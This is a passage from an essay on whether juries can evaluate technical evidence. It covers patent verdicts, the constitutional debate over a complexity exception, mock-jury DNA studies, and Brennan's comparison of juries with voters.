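The jury figure comes from only thirty-six patent claims, so the true rate could be anywhere from just under half to almost 80%. Moore therefore also looked at 127 jury trials from 1990 to 2000, and found that the American side won 72% of them. American patent holders won 88% of their cases against foreign companies, while foreign patent holders won 46% of theirs against American companies. These figures imply that the American side held the patent in about half of the trials, so juries' general preference for patent holders can't explain why the American side won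 more often.

Moore thinks it unlikely that foreign companies had weaker cases. Foreign inventors received about 45% of American patents, but foreign owners brought only 13% of the lawsuits, which suggests that they sued only when they had a good case. If their cases were weak, judges should have noticed too. Still, some of the difference could arise because the parties influence whether a judge or a jury decides, or because some lawyers are better at persuading judges than juries. In a further analysis that accounted for other features of the cases, foreign defendants clearly did worse before juries, but foreign patent holders' disadvantage was not statistically significant. An earlier study of federal civil cases in general, by Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg, had found that foreign parties won more often than American ones.

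In *Populism and Patents*, Moore (2007) reports a similar pattern for individuals, who won 74% of patent jury trials against corporations. Some of them may have had stronger cases, since a lone inventor needs a promising one to find a lawyer willing to litigate against a large company. But a company's nationality and size don't affect how its product works, so if they influence verdicts, some real jurors are relying on something like a peripheral cue when the technology is hard to judge.

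### When the Patent Office looks again

Since 2012, companies accused of infringing a patent have been able to ask a board of technically trained judges at the Patent Office to reconsider whether the patent is valid, so we can sometimes compare a jury's answer with that of specialists. In 2021 a Texas jury ordered Intel to pay VLSI Technology about $2.18 billion for infringing two computer chip patents. Two years later the board found the disputed claims in both patents invalid. The federal appeals court for patent cases separately overturned the infringement finding on one patent and the damages for the other.

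However, the jury and the board apply different standards of proof. If the evidence makes it 65% likely that an invention was obvious, a jury should uphold the patent because it needs clear and convincing evidence to invalidate it, while the board should cancel the patent because it needs only a preponderance of the evidence. The board may also see earlier publications that the jury never saw, and it agrees to review only patents that face a plausible challenge. So even if the board cancelled most of the patents it reviewed, we couldn't treat that share as juries' error rate.

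### The argument for a complexity exception

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury "in suits at common law", which excludes cases that English courts of equity decided without one. In a footnote to *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970), the Supreme Court listed three considerations for telling the two apart. The last, as *The Right to Trial by Jury in Complex Civil Litigation* recounts, was "the practical abilities and limitations of juries". Several trial judges in the late 1970s took this as permission to refuse a jury when a case seemed too complex.

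The judge in a set of lawsuits over the collapse of U.S. Financial, a property company, denied requests for a jury because he expected the trial to last two years and doubted that any jury could understand the company's accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him in 1979 (*In re U. S. Financial Securities Litigation*), holding that the Seventh Amendment right to a jury has no exception for complex cases.

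The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, disagreed the next year in *In Re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1980). American television makers had accused Japanese competitors of conspiring to sell at artificially low prices. The alleged conspiracy had lasted at least thirty years and involved almost a hundred firms. Nine years of preparation had produced millions of documents, and the trial judge expected the trial to take a year.

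The court relied on the Fifth Amendment, which promises due process of law. According to *The Right to Jury Trial in Complex Litigation*, it held that the parties have no right to a jury that cannot decide with "a reasonable understanding of the evidence and the relevant legal standards". The argument depends on five claims:

1. Due process entitles the parties to a decision by someone who reasonably understands the case.
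2. Some cases are beyond the understanding of any ordinary jury.
3. A judge could understand those cases.
4. Courts can identify them before trial.
5. The right to due process outweighs the right to a jury when the two conflict.

The claim that due process requires jurors to understand the case is a matter of principle, and it resembles Brewer's "intellectual due process". Few people would accept a verdict from jurors who had understood nothing, so the claim is hard to reject outright, but it does not specify how much understanding is enough.

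Only very difficult trials could show that some cases are too hard for any jury, and the studies of judge-jury agreement include few of them. The best-known example is a lawsuit against IBM in the 1970s. After five months of evidence about the computer industry, the judge dismissed a deadlocked jury. Moore quotes the judge's questioning of the jurors, one of whom explained software as "the paper software". Only one of the eleven had even a limited technical education. The judge ordered that any retrial be held without a jury. Unlike the other trial judges who refused juries, he had watched one struggle. But his questions tested whether jurors could define terms, not whether they could tell which side had the better case, and a deadlock can also mean that the evidence was close.

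The argument for replacing a jury with a judge requires showing both that the jury failed and that a judge would have succeeded. Judges have some advantages in a year-long trial, since they can reread the transcript and ask for clarification. But most have no training in the technology, and few have much practice with it. Moore counted more than 600 active trial judges and about 100 patent trials a year, which averages one trial per judge every six years, although some courts hear far more than others. The Ninth Circuit doubted that one judge would understand a case better than a group of jurors, and expected lawyers to make the evidence comprehensible to either. If a case is so technical that only a specialist can follow it, the due process argument also counts against most judges.

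Courts also have to predict before trial how difficult a case will be, when each side has a reason to exaggerate. The Japanese companies said jurors would have to compare the technical features of thousands of products. The American companies said they could group televisions by features such as screen size. The trial judge thought the truth was somewhere in between. *U.S. Financial* involved eighteen lawsuits when the judge refused a jury, but only six were active by the appeal. The Third Circuit told judges to consider how large a case is, how difficult its concepts are, and how easily the court could separate its issues. These criteria are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether they predict bad verdicts.

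The two courts disagreed most directly about which right should prevail. The Ninth Circuit thought that practical difficulties could not override an explicit constitutional right. Loo (1981) defends the Third Circuit's position in *A Rationale for an Exception to the Seventh Amendment*, arguing that an exception needed for due process is consistent with the right to a jury.

Supporters of an exception also claimed that English courts had taken complex cases away from juries in the eighteenth century. *Presenting Technical Material to a Jury* describes how lawyers for the American television makers, who wanted a jury, hired a historian, who found no good basis for this claim. IBM's lawyers hired Lord Devlin, a retired English judge, who reached the opposite conclusion. Judges who were not historians thus had to choose between the two sides' experts, as jurors do.

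The Supreme Court has never directly resolved the disagreement, but it has given the exception little support. In *Granfinanciera v. Nordberg* (1989), it read the *Ross* footnote as concerning whether Congress may send some disputes to specialised tribunals, not whether a case is too hard for a jury. The Third Circuit's ruling still stands in its region, but judges there have hardly ever used it. The television case never went to trial, because the Supreme Court ruled for the Japanese companies in 1986 on whether the evidence of a conspiracy was strong enough to need one.

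Juries have lost technical questions in other ways. Under *Markman*, judges interpret patents, and in *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled that the Patent Office's board may cancel a patent without a jury. The Court reasoned that a patent is a right the government grants and can reconsider, not that jurors would fail to understand it.

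## What deliberation and trial procedure change

A jury can understand a case much better or much worse than its average member. Suppose in the printer's case only one juror in four sees, as Daniel does, that age could explain the study. If such a juror can always convince the others, a jury of twelve will get the point right 97% of the time, because it will almost always include at least one. If the jury instead adopts its initial majority view, it will be right about 3% of the time, counting an even split as a coin toss.

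Real juries usually side with their initial majority. Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed the first votes in criminal trials from interviews with jurors, and found that the side with more votes at the start won about nine times in ten. Discussion may still be useful, since the initial majority may be right and jurors sometimes talk before the first vote.

Discussion can also change jurors' votes without improving their understanding. If Ruth accepts the point about age only because she trusts Daniel, she is still deferring, and a test of her knowledge would show no improvement.

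### The mitochondrial DNA experiment

Dann, Hans and Kaye's *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (2004) measured what discussion adds by questioning mock jurors before and after they deliberated. The 480 participants had come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty but were not needed that day. They formed sixty juries of eight and watched a seventy-minute video of a bank robbery trial based on a real Connecticut case.

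Police had found two hairs in a sweatshirt that the robber had apparently thrown away. Mitochondrial DNA from the hairs matched the defendant's. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, so everyone in the same maternal line shares it. A match therefore narrows the list of suspects but can't identify one person.

The two experts agreed that the hairs matched but disagreed about how much the match proved. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005), the prosecution's expert said that about 6 men in a local population of 29,000 would match, while the defence's expert put the number at 57. She argued that one person's cells can carry slightly different versions of this DNA, a condition called heteroplasmy, so the laboratory couldn't rule out men whose profiles differed from the hairs at a single point.

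Jurors' average score on eight factual questions rose from 5.6 before deliberation to 5.8 afterwards. The gain was small but probably not due to chance. Results varied a lot between questions, including two about probability that the score did not include.

| What jurors had to recognise | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial DNA comes only from the mother | 84% | 89% |
| Mitochondria are outside the cell's nucleus | 70% | 67% |
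| The laboratory compares about 600 points in the DNA | 58% | 68% |
| A match means the same sequence in both samples | 59% | 66% |
| The match still matters even though other men could have left the hairs | 51% | 51% |
| The match excludes at least 99% of the population | 69% | 69% |
| The match does not mean a 1% chance that someone else did it | 43% | 32% |

Deliberation helped jurors with some of the biology but not with the probabilities. The last question tests the prosecutor's fallacy, and more jurors fell for it after deliberating than before. When Dann and colleagues added the two probability questions about the 99% and the 1% to the score, deliberation no longer improved it. They note that a juror who already thought the defendant as likely guilty as not could arrive at about 1% without committing the fallacy, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been defensible.

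The defendant mentioned a half-brother who lived in town and had the same father but a different mother. Nobody at the trial told the jurors whether he could be the source of the DNA. Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007) found in *Science in the Jury Box* that all but three of the sixty juries discussed him, and that after deliberation 90% of jurors correctly said such a brother could not be the source. "I eliminated the brother because they don't have the same mother," one juror explained. This is good evidence that jurors reasoned on the merits, since they had to apply what the experts taught them to a new fact.

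The jurors had more trouble where the experts conflicted. The prosecutor argued that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because the defendant didn't have it. This was wrong because the defence's point was about how many other men the laboratory should have counted. About two-thirds of jurors answered a question on this correctly after deliberating, but the recordings show several repeating the prosecutor's argument to each other. One said that it "kind of washes away a lot of the defense case". The jurors may have found it easier to learn what both experts agreed on than to judge which expert was right when they disagreed.

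Hans reports that jurors with less formal education, who started with lower scores, gained most from deliberation. Jurors who understood the science may have taught those who didn't, but people with low scores also had more room to improve on the eight-question test. Only ten of the 480 jurors had not finished high school, and six of those ten were in the group that received every study aid. No group took the test twice without deliberating, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again. Education remained the strongest predictor of scores after deliberation, so discussion narrowed the gap without closing it.

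*Science in the jury box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the research, concludes that most jurors can understand and use scientific evidence, though courts should expect errors. That conclusion is reasonable for facts on which the experts agree. It is harder to say whether the juries reached good verdicts, because the researchers deliberately made the other evidence ambiguous. After watching the same video, twenty juries convicted, twenty-six acquitted and fourteen could not agree.

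In 36 of the 60 juries, at least one juror explicitly combined the DNA match with other evidence. One juror started with the defence's 57 men and narrowed them down by the robber's build, his scar and the defendant's sudden wealth. This is the right way to use a match, as in the example of the van and the depot, and no witness had taught the jurors to do it. Of these 36 juries, 44% convicted, compared with 17% of the other 24. Dann and colleagues caution that the argument may not have caused the convictions, since jurors who already favoured a guilty verdict had more reason to make it.

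### When discussion strengthens a shared mistake

Psychologists have found that after a group discusses an issue, its average opinion often moves further in the direction it already leaned. They call this group polarisation. In a group that mostly leans one way, people tend to hear more arguments for their side than against it, and they become more confident when they learn that others agree.

In 1976, David Myers and Martin Kaplan showed that discussion polarised simulated juries. It made jurors surer of guilt when the evidence against a defendant was strong, and more lenient when it was weak. Both shifts were in the right direction, and polarisation does harm only when most of the group starts out wrong.

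Suppose twelve jurors judge an expert independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 75% of the time, counting a tie as a coin toss. If a persuasive but mistaken witness cuts each juror's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time. Following the majority is therefore more accurate than relying on a single juror in the first case, but less accurate in the second.

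The DNA experiment roughly fits this pattern. Most jurors were right at first about what a match is and how many points the laboratory compares, and more were right afterwards. Fewer than half were right at first about the prosecutor's fallacy, and that share fell. The exception was the share who knew where mitochondria are, which started high but fell slightly.

Polarisation also affects damages. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman compared the punitive damages that individual mock jurors favoured with the sums their juries then agreed on. In 27% of the juries, the final award was at least as high as the highest sum any member had favoured before deliberating. These juries were deciding how much to punish a company, not whether a scientist was right, but jurors' anger at a company may also affect how they judge causation, as it might have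 done in the Hopkins trial.

Deliberation is least likely to correct a mistake that all the jurors share and none has the knowledge to notice. If one juror mishears a date, the other eleven can correct it, but if an expert wrongly convinces all twelve that asbestosis always gets worse, none of them will object.

### Jurors who know the subject

A juror who already knows the subject could raise it. *Embedded experts on real juries*, a 2014 article by Diamond, Mary Rose and Beth Murphy, reports that jurors with relevant occupational expertise are now common. Older research cited by Cooper and colleagues found that people with special knowledge often didn't get onto juries for long trials. More than half of the states have abolished automatic exemptions for professions such as medicine and law. Lawyers don't always strike people with relevant expertise, and some experienced trial lawyers welcome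 them.

Judges give these jurors conflicting instructions. They must decide the facts from the evidence presented in court, but also consider that evidence in light of their experience. A nurse can hardly forget what she knows about infections while listening to testimony about one. But if she tells the other jurors how quickly an infection spreads, she may be giving them a fact that no witness mentioned.

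Diamond had earlier concluded from the filmed Arizona deliberations, in a passage Hans quotes, that jurors who understood the evidence better helped the others and tended to have the most influence. If so, a jury may understand nearly as much as its best-informed member. That would help to answer Learned Hand's objection that experts draw on experience foreign to jurors, since at least one juror may have experience closer to the expert's.

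But a juror with expertise doesn't face the same checks as an expert witness. No judge examines the nurse's qualifications, neither side can cross-examine her, and the lawyers may never learn what she said. She may know a lot about nursing but little about the rare complication in the case. Jurors who can't judge between two specialists may be no better at telling whether she is right, and may trust her more than either specialist because nobody is paying her to take a side.

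Influence in a jury probably depends on social status as well as knowledge. In the DNA experiment, the leaders whom juries chose had taken slightly more mathematics and science courses than the other jurors, and defined mitochondrial DNA a little more accurately. They also had higher incomes, and thirty-eight of the sixty were men, though men made up less than half of the participants.

Diamond, Rose and Murphy oppose automatically removing jurors with specialist knowledge, partly because that would make juries less representative. This seems right for most trials, where the specialist is one of several jurors contributing to the discussion. Keeping the specialist is riskier when a trial depends on a single technical point and only one juror claims to understand it.

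### Correcting mistakes about the law

Discussion is easiest to assess when jurors talk about the law, because their comments can be checked against the judge's instructions. In another study of the fifty filmed Arizona trials, published in 2012, Diamond, Murphy and Rose found that about 19% of jurors' comments about the instructions were wrong. Other jurors, or occasionally the judge, corrected 47% of these errors, which left roughly one comment in ten wrong. The researchers concluded that errors affected the damages in seven of the fifty cases but did not change any verdict on liability.

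These figures support a favourable view of deliberation. Four-fifths of the comments were accurate, and discussion corrected nearly half of the mistakes, whereas jurors voting alone would have had nobody to correct them. The remaining mistakes never changed who won.

Jurors left more than half of the mistakes uncorrected, even though an authoritative answer existed. Errors affected the award in one case in seven. The researchers counted only mistakes that somebody said aloud, and had to infer from the discussion which ones affected the award.

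The 47% figure is probably optimistic for disputes between experts. Any juror who remembers the judge's instruction can correct someone who misstates the burden of proof. But if someone misstates what a study showed, the jury may be unable to settle the resulting argument, because the experts gave opposite accounts.

### Notes, questions, notebooks and checklists

Reformers have tried to help jurors by giving them ways to record and organise the evidence. Dann, a retired Arizona judge, had championed many of these reforms, and the DNA experiment tested four of them. Ten juries received no aids, and each combination below went to a different ten juries.

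| Study aids | Average before deliberation, out of 8 | Average after deliberation, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

The notebooks contained the experts' slides, a glossary and a list of witnesses. The checklist took jurors through the DNA evidence in steps, from whether the sweatshirt was the robber's to how many local men could have left the hairs.

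None of the five groups with aids did significantly better than the group with none. The evidence for notebooks and checklists comes from other comparisons. After deliberation, juries with notebooks, checklists or all four aids did better than juries that could only take notes. But the note-takers' average had fallen during deliberation, perhaps by chance, which made it easier for the other juries to score higher. Jurors with notebooks also did better than all those without. People who said they had used the checklist or notebook scored higher than those who hadn't, even allowing for education, but people who choose to read a checklist may be more careful anyway.

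The benefit was small at best. Juries with all four aids finished only 0.37 of a question ahead of those with none. According to the National Institute of Justice, the notebooks also included the checklist, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. Hans is more favourable, saying that jurors with some of these aids, especially notebooks and checklists, performed better. The figures better support Dann and colleagues' original conclusion that the effect on comprehension "may be modest".

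Jurors were much more enthusiastic. Nine in ten of those with notebooks rated them at least somewhat helpful. But in twenty juries the researchers counted only seventeen references to the notebooks' contents, apart from jurors' own notes, so people's sense that they are well informed is weak evidence that they are.

Letting jurors take notes and ask questions did not improve their scores, but a seventy-minute video was a poor test of either. Notes should matter more when jurors have to remember testimony from weeks earlier. Only 22% of those allowed to ask questions did so, and they received written answers from experts outside the trial, not from the witnesses they had doubts about.

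Unlike the notebooks and checklist in this experiment, note-taking and questions by jurors have also been tested in real courtrooms. Heuer and Penrod persuaded judges around the United States to allow them in randomly chosen trials and not in others. Jurors who could ask questions felt better informed, and neither practice caused the problems critics had predicted, but the researchers found little sign that notes improved memory. These findings are a good reason to allow both practices, but not to expect much better verdicts.

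### Changing how jurors hear the experts

A more ambitious reform is for judges to schedule opposing experts back to back. In an ordinary trial, the defendant's toxicologist may testify weeks after the plaintiff's. Hans recommends the change, citing Diamond's argument that it would help jurors compare the experts. This is plausible, especially for a dispute like the one over heteroplasmy, where jurors had to notice that the prosecutor had not answered the defence's point. But Hans cites no test of whether the change works.

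Some courts have the experts testify together, so that they can question each other while the judge leads the discussion. Australian judges have used this method most, but usually in cases without a jury, so their experience can't show whether jurors would follow the exchange or just side with the quicker debater. In Boudreau and McCubbins's maths experiment, letting experts reply to each other helped listeners on easy problems but not on hard ones. Joint testimony may therefore be least useful to jurors on hard technical questions, where they need the most help.

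Tutorials are meant to teach jurors the background before they hear the experts disagree. In patent cases, the parties often give the judge one. Hans says a few studies suggest that such teaching helps people understand statistics and causation. Hans also describes a small study in which a Federal Judicial Center video greatly increased people's knowledge of patents. Some patent lawyers objected that the video favoured the Patent Office's view and so might bias jurors towards patent holders. The video also explained how the patent system works but not the technology in a particular case. Courts use such material, but these studies measured what people learned and did not test whether they chose the right expert.

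Tutorials should work best on mistakes that recur from case to case. Hans and two colleagues recommend tables that show jurors how to combine a DNA match with other evidence, which would address the fallacy that deliberation made worse. A judge could present the same table in every trial with DNA evidence. A neutral lesson on a disputed chemical would be much harder to prepare, because the experts may disagree about what belongs in it.

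Court-appointed experts would let jurors defer to someone neither side had chosen. Federal judges can already appoint them but rarely do. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial judges and found that only about one in five had ever appointed one. The judges who had done so reported that the outcome was almost always consistent with the expert's advice. The panel on breast implants shows how useful such advice can be when the parties' witnesses obscure a large body of research.

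The same influence becomes a risk when the judge appoints a specialist from one side of a genuine scientific dispute, because jurors may treat a contested opinion as neutral. A panel of experts reduces that risk but costs more. The survey shows that appointed experts are influential, but it does not show that they make verdicts more accurate. The National Institute of Justice listed both tutorials and court-appointed experts among the reforms that still needed evaluation.

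### Changing who sits on the jury

Many state civil juries have six members, and federal ones often have eight. If one person in ten knows enough statistics to spot a confound, a jury of six has a 47% chance of including such a person, and a jury of twelve a 72% chance. Hans says larger juries represent the community better and are better at finding facts. A 1997 meta-analysis by Michael Saks and Mollie Marti found that larger juries deliberated longer and more often included members of minorities, but also more often failed to reach a verdict. Some of the studies it covered involved real juries, but most of the evidence on how jury size affects memory of testimony comes from simulations.

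A larger jury can be more likely to get the answer wrong when jurors tend to make the same mistake. In the earlier example, where each juror has a 40% chance of being right, the majority on a six-person jury would be right about 32% of the time, compared with about 25% on a twelve-person jury. The case for twelve jurors is strongest when they are likely to make different mistakes or when one of them can explain the right answer to the rest.

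Diverse juries may deliberate better. Hans describes two mock jury studies, published in 2022, in which Amanda Bergold and Kovera varied the juries' diversity. Members of diverse juries made more high-quality contributions to the discussion. In an older experiment, juries that included some opponents of the death penalty remembered the evidence more accurately than juries without any. These simulations suggest that people prepare better arguments, or check more facts, when they expect disagreement, but they don't show that diverse juries are better at choosing between scientific experts.

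Special juries would select people for their education or technical knowledge. England and the United States used them for many years, and Hans notes that no court has held that they violate the U.S. Constitution. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018) lists them among the more controversial remedies, and Hans warns against them.

A court that selected jurors by their degrees would exclude many people who could follow the evidence and admit some who couldn't. Education was the strongest predictor of understanding in the DNA experiment, which is the best argument for special juries. But education, science courses, attitudes to science and several other characteristics together explained only about a quarter of the variation in jurors' scores.

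Education doesn't remove bias either. Hans cites research in which people who knew more about science were more biased when they evaluated claims about climate change, perhaps because they were better at finding reasons to reject unwelcome evidence. Specialists might avoid the prosecutor's fallacy but still favour their own profession's methods or assumptions. If most members of a special jury had the same training, they would be more likely to miss the same problem, and discussing the case would make them more confident that they hadn't missed anything.

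## From jurors to voters

Epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more, is a political counterpart to special juries. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the well educated. A more recent proposal would require citizens to pass an exam before they could vote, and one prominent argument for it starts from juries.

### Brennan's three juries

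In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines three juries, each convicting a defendant. The first pays no attention to the trial. The second follows some of the evidence but decides by wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The third convicts a man because he is Muslim. Afterwards, the jurors admit how they decided. Brennan thinks the defendant would have no duty to accept any of these verdicts, and that a government would act unjustly by knowingly enforcing one.

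It wouldn't matter if the defendant turned out to be guilty. Brennan compares the case to that of a doctor who lets a witch doctor choose a patient's drug by reading the letters in alphabet soup. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the letters spell the right drug. It also wouldn't help if the same jurors had decided their other cases well, because this defendant's liberty depends on this verdict. Brewer's "intellectual due process" makes a similar demand of jurors.

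Brennan's general rule, which he calls the competence principle, is that when a government will impose a high-stakes decision by force, competent and reasonable people must make it in a competent and reasonable way. He argues that this rule covers elections too, because voters choose the people who run the government. Governments start wars and turn recessions into depressions, and their citizens can't opt out of the results. If most voters choose at random, by wishful thinking or out of racism, they impose a ruler on everyone else, including children, resident foreigners and the minority who voted carefully. Brennan concludes that universal suffrage is unjust, and that a voter exam on basic social science and the candidates would be less unjust.

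### Objections to the comparison

Jury practice is a poor model for testing voters, because jurors don't take an exam. Courts dismiss prospective jurors who seem biased and assume the rest are competent. If a judge orders a new trial because a jury misbehaved, another untested jury hears the case.

Courts also avoid asking how a jury reached its verdict. On the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, a reader discussing Brennan's argument cites *Tanner v. United States* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let a verdict stand despite reports that jurors had drunk alcohol and taken drugs during the trial. In 2017 the Court made an exception for clear evidence that a juror had relied on racial prejudice, so American law agrees with Brennan most clearly about the prejudiced jury.

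Brennan can reply that the law should be stricter, since his principle is a moral one. But he then has to say how competent jurors must be. If they must be able to notice a confound in a study, most juries would probably fail, and courts should not enforce many of their verdicts about toxic chemicals. If they only have to listen and try to be fair, most juries would pass, but so would many voters who would fail an economics exam.

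Another objection is that an electorate can choose well even if most voters are ignorant. Suppose a million people vote, 98% of them by tossing a coin, while the other 2% know which candidate is better. The coin-tossers split almost evenly, so the better candidate wins with about 510,000 votes. Political theorists call this the miracle of aggregation. It works only if the ignorant voters' mistakes cancel out. If 52% of them vote for the worse candidate, that candidate wins with about 510,000 votes. Brennan cites research suggesting that real voters' mistakes do not cancel out. The economist Bryan Caplan found that voters make systematic errors about economics, and the political scientist Scott Althaus found that well-informed citizens have systematically different preferences from uninformed ones.

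*That Same Old Song* (2015), a reply to a book by Somin, defends the electorate in another way. It argues that Somin commits a fallacy of composition by assuming that the public must have the faults of its individual members. Collective opinion is more stable and coherent than most individuals' opinions, and it responds better to the best available information. The warning against judging an electorate by its average member is reasonable, but stable and coherent opinions can still be wrong. The paper also blames politicians' lies and the role of money in elections for much of what goes wrong, an argument much like Lempert's defence of jurors.

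The philosopher David Estlund accepts that restricting the vote might lead to better decisions, but he rejects a voter exam. He thinks nobody should hold power on a basis that some reasonable people could reject, and reasonable people will disagree about what the exam should cover. They could also worry that the people who pass share some hidden bias that outweighs their extra knowledge. Brennan accepts these objections for the sake of argument but replies that a minimum voting age has the same fault. It excludes some capable seventeen-year-olds and admits incompetent adults, yet he doesn't consider it a horrible injustice.

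The comparison with age is weaker than it looks, because a governing party could change an exam's questions but not who is eighteen. Many Southern states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting until Congress intervened in 1965. Brennan acknowledges that a government might abuse the exam and that nobody knows how well it would work. He suggests trying it first in one relatively uncorrupt state, such as New Hampshire.

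Some readers of the Oxford blog object that trials and elections have different purposes. A jury has to find out what happened, while voters also express what they want their government to do. This is a good objection for questions of value, but many policies also depend on facts that voters can get wrong, such as whether a chemical causes cancer.

Juries have purposes besides accuracy. Solomon's *The Political Puzzle of the Civil Jury* (2012) examines claims that civil juries restrain governments and companies, bring community values into the law, make the courts more legitimate and turn jurors into more active citizens. He tentatively concludes that these benefits are smaller than the jury's defenders suppose. If he is right, they can't make up for many bad verdicts.

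### Why voters learn so little

Brennan and the law professor Somin both think voters know little about politics because they have little reason to learn. The economist Anthony Downs set out this theory in 1957. One vote almost never decides an election, so people who study the candidates only to vote well gain almost nothing by it. Choosing not to study them is therefore sensible, and scholars call this rational ignorance.

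Somin puts the odds of casting the deciding vote in a presidential election at about one in sixty million, or less. He cites a 2006 poll in which 58% of Americans could not name the three branches of the federal government. In 2009, the House of Representatives passed a "cap and trade" bill to limit global warming, and only 24% of people in another poll knew that it was about the environment.

Voters also have little reason to be fair-minded about what they do know, which Caplan calls "rational irrationality". A mistaken belief about trade policy does almost no harm to the person who holds it, so people can follow politics as sports fans follow a team, cheering for their own side and dismissing bad news about it.

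Jurors come from the same public, but Somin thinks they have more reason to make an effort. He imagines someone who cares a little about other people, and counts a benefit to a fellow citizen as worth 1/1000 of the same benefit to himself. For this person, a correct vote for president is worth about $15. At odds of one in sixty million, that figure implies that the better candidate would benefit the country by about $900 billion, or roughly $3,000 per person:

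$900 billion × 1/1000 × 1/60,000,000 = $15

Suppose the same person serves on a jury in a $100,000 case. If his vote is certain to decide the case, a correct vote is worth $100 to him, and if it has an even chance of doing so, $50:

$100,000 × 1/1000 × 1 = $100

$100,000 × 1/1000 × 1/2 = $50

Somin's assumption that a juror's vote has at least an even chance of deciding the case seems generous, though. If nine of twelve jurors are enough for a verdict, one juror's vote matters only when the other eleven split eight to three. If each of those eleven is equally likely to favour either side, this happens about 16% of the time, which would make the vote worth about $16. When a verdict must be unanimous, each juror can block it, but a lone holdout may cause only a retrial. But jurors can also persuade each other, and few voters can influence an election that way.

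The time and effort it takes to pay attention probably matter more than the value of the vote. Voters have to give up free time to learn about the candidates, but jurors, as Somin points out, have to sit in the courtroom anyway, so listening takes little extra effort.

Incentives also can't explain why juries have trouble with difficult science. By Somin's calculation, a correct vote was worth more than $1 million to each juror who decided the $2.18 billion patent case against Intel. Those jurors had far more reason to concentrate than jurors in a car accident case, but concentrating would not have taught them how a computer chip works. Somin accepts that extra effort may not be enough in complex, technical cases.

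### How a trial differs from an election

Trials also help jurors by usually limiting them to a narrow question, such as whether a company is liable for one person's injury. A single vote for president covers judges, defence, taxes, trade and the environment.

Jurors must also listen to evidence from both sides and then to each other. Most voters make little effort to learn about politics, and those who follow it closely often read only what they already agree with. Trials tend to involve strangers and fairly specific events, so Somin expects ideology to affect jurors less than voters.

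These advantages shrink when a case touches on politics. Somin cites a study by the economist Scott Wentland, which found that juries award higher punitive damages in areas with more Democrats. Awards were $238,000 higher on average when the percentage of Democrats was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas. Areas with more Democrats differ in other ways too, so politics may not explain all of the gap.

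### Whether knowledge makes bias worse

Jurors or voters who know a great deal may still use that knowledge to defend conclusions they want to reach. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and some have argued that it is worst among the best reasoners. If so, both special juries and voter exams would select the people most prone to it.

The best-known evidence comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of science and skill with numbers. People with higher scores were slightly less worried, the opposite of what we would expect if people were unconcerned because they didn't understand the science.

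People's values mattered much more. Those who favoured equality and collective action rated the risk at 7.4 on average, while those who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom rated it at 3.15. The gap was wider among people with higher scores. The pattern was the same for nuclear power.

Kahan and colleagues explain this with an argument much like rational ignorance. An ordinary person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but it can affect his friendships. If a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City worries aloud about climate change, his colleagues might avoid him, so he is better off agreeing with them. Most jurors don't face this pressure, because their friends are unlikely to care what they think about a cleaning solvent.

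The survey is much stronger evidence that values matter than that knowledge makes people more biased. The correlation between knowledge scores and concern was 0.08 among people who favoured equality and −0.12 among those who favoured hierarchy. Zero would mean no relationship, so knowledge explained less than 2% of the differences in concern within either group. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, also object that such evidence is only correlational and doesn't separate people's politics from their prior beliefs. Someone who already doubts climate change may reject a new argument for it because of those doubts, rather than to protect a political identity.

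*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) tested the theory more directly by giving people invented results from a study of either a skin cream or gun control. The results were easy to misread. In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Anyone who compares only 223 with 107 will think that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the results favour gun control.

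People who were good with numbers interpreted the results more accurately than others when the results concerned skin cream, or when the correct answer about gun control suited their politics. When the correct answer went against their politics, they did no better than anyone else.

This finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People showed a clear bias: they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But skill with numbers helped them just as much when the answer did not suit their politics. Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier successful replication by independent researchers, six failures and three mixed results, although at least one of the six failures found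 part of the effect.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found that people favoured results that suited them, and that more numerate people were better at telling two invented studies apart. It could not determine whether numeracy changed how strongly people favoured their own side.

The evidence therefore supports the view that people are generally biased towards their own side, but there is little evidence that able people are more biased. This weakens one objection to special juries and voter exams, because the people they selected would probably read evidence more accurately. But an exam could not remove those people's bias towards their own side.

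Leaving decisions to elected politicians would not remove the bias either. Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026) compared politicians and citizens in eight countries and found that politicians were more divided along ideological lines over human-caused climate change (*Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians than among citizens*).

### Juries for public policy

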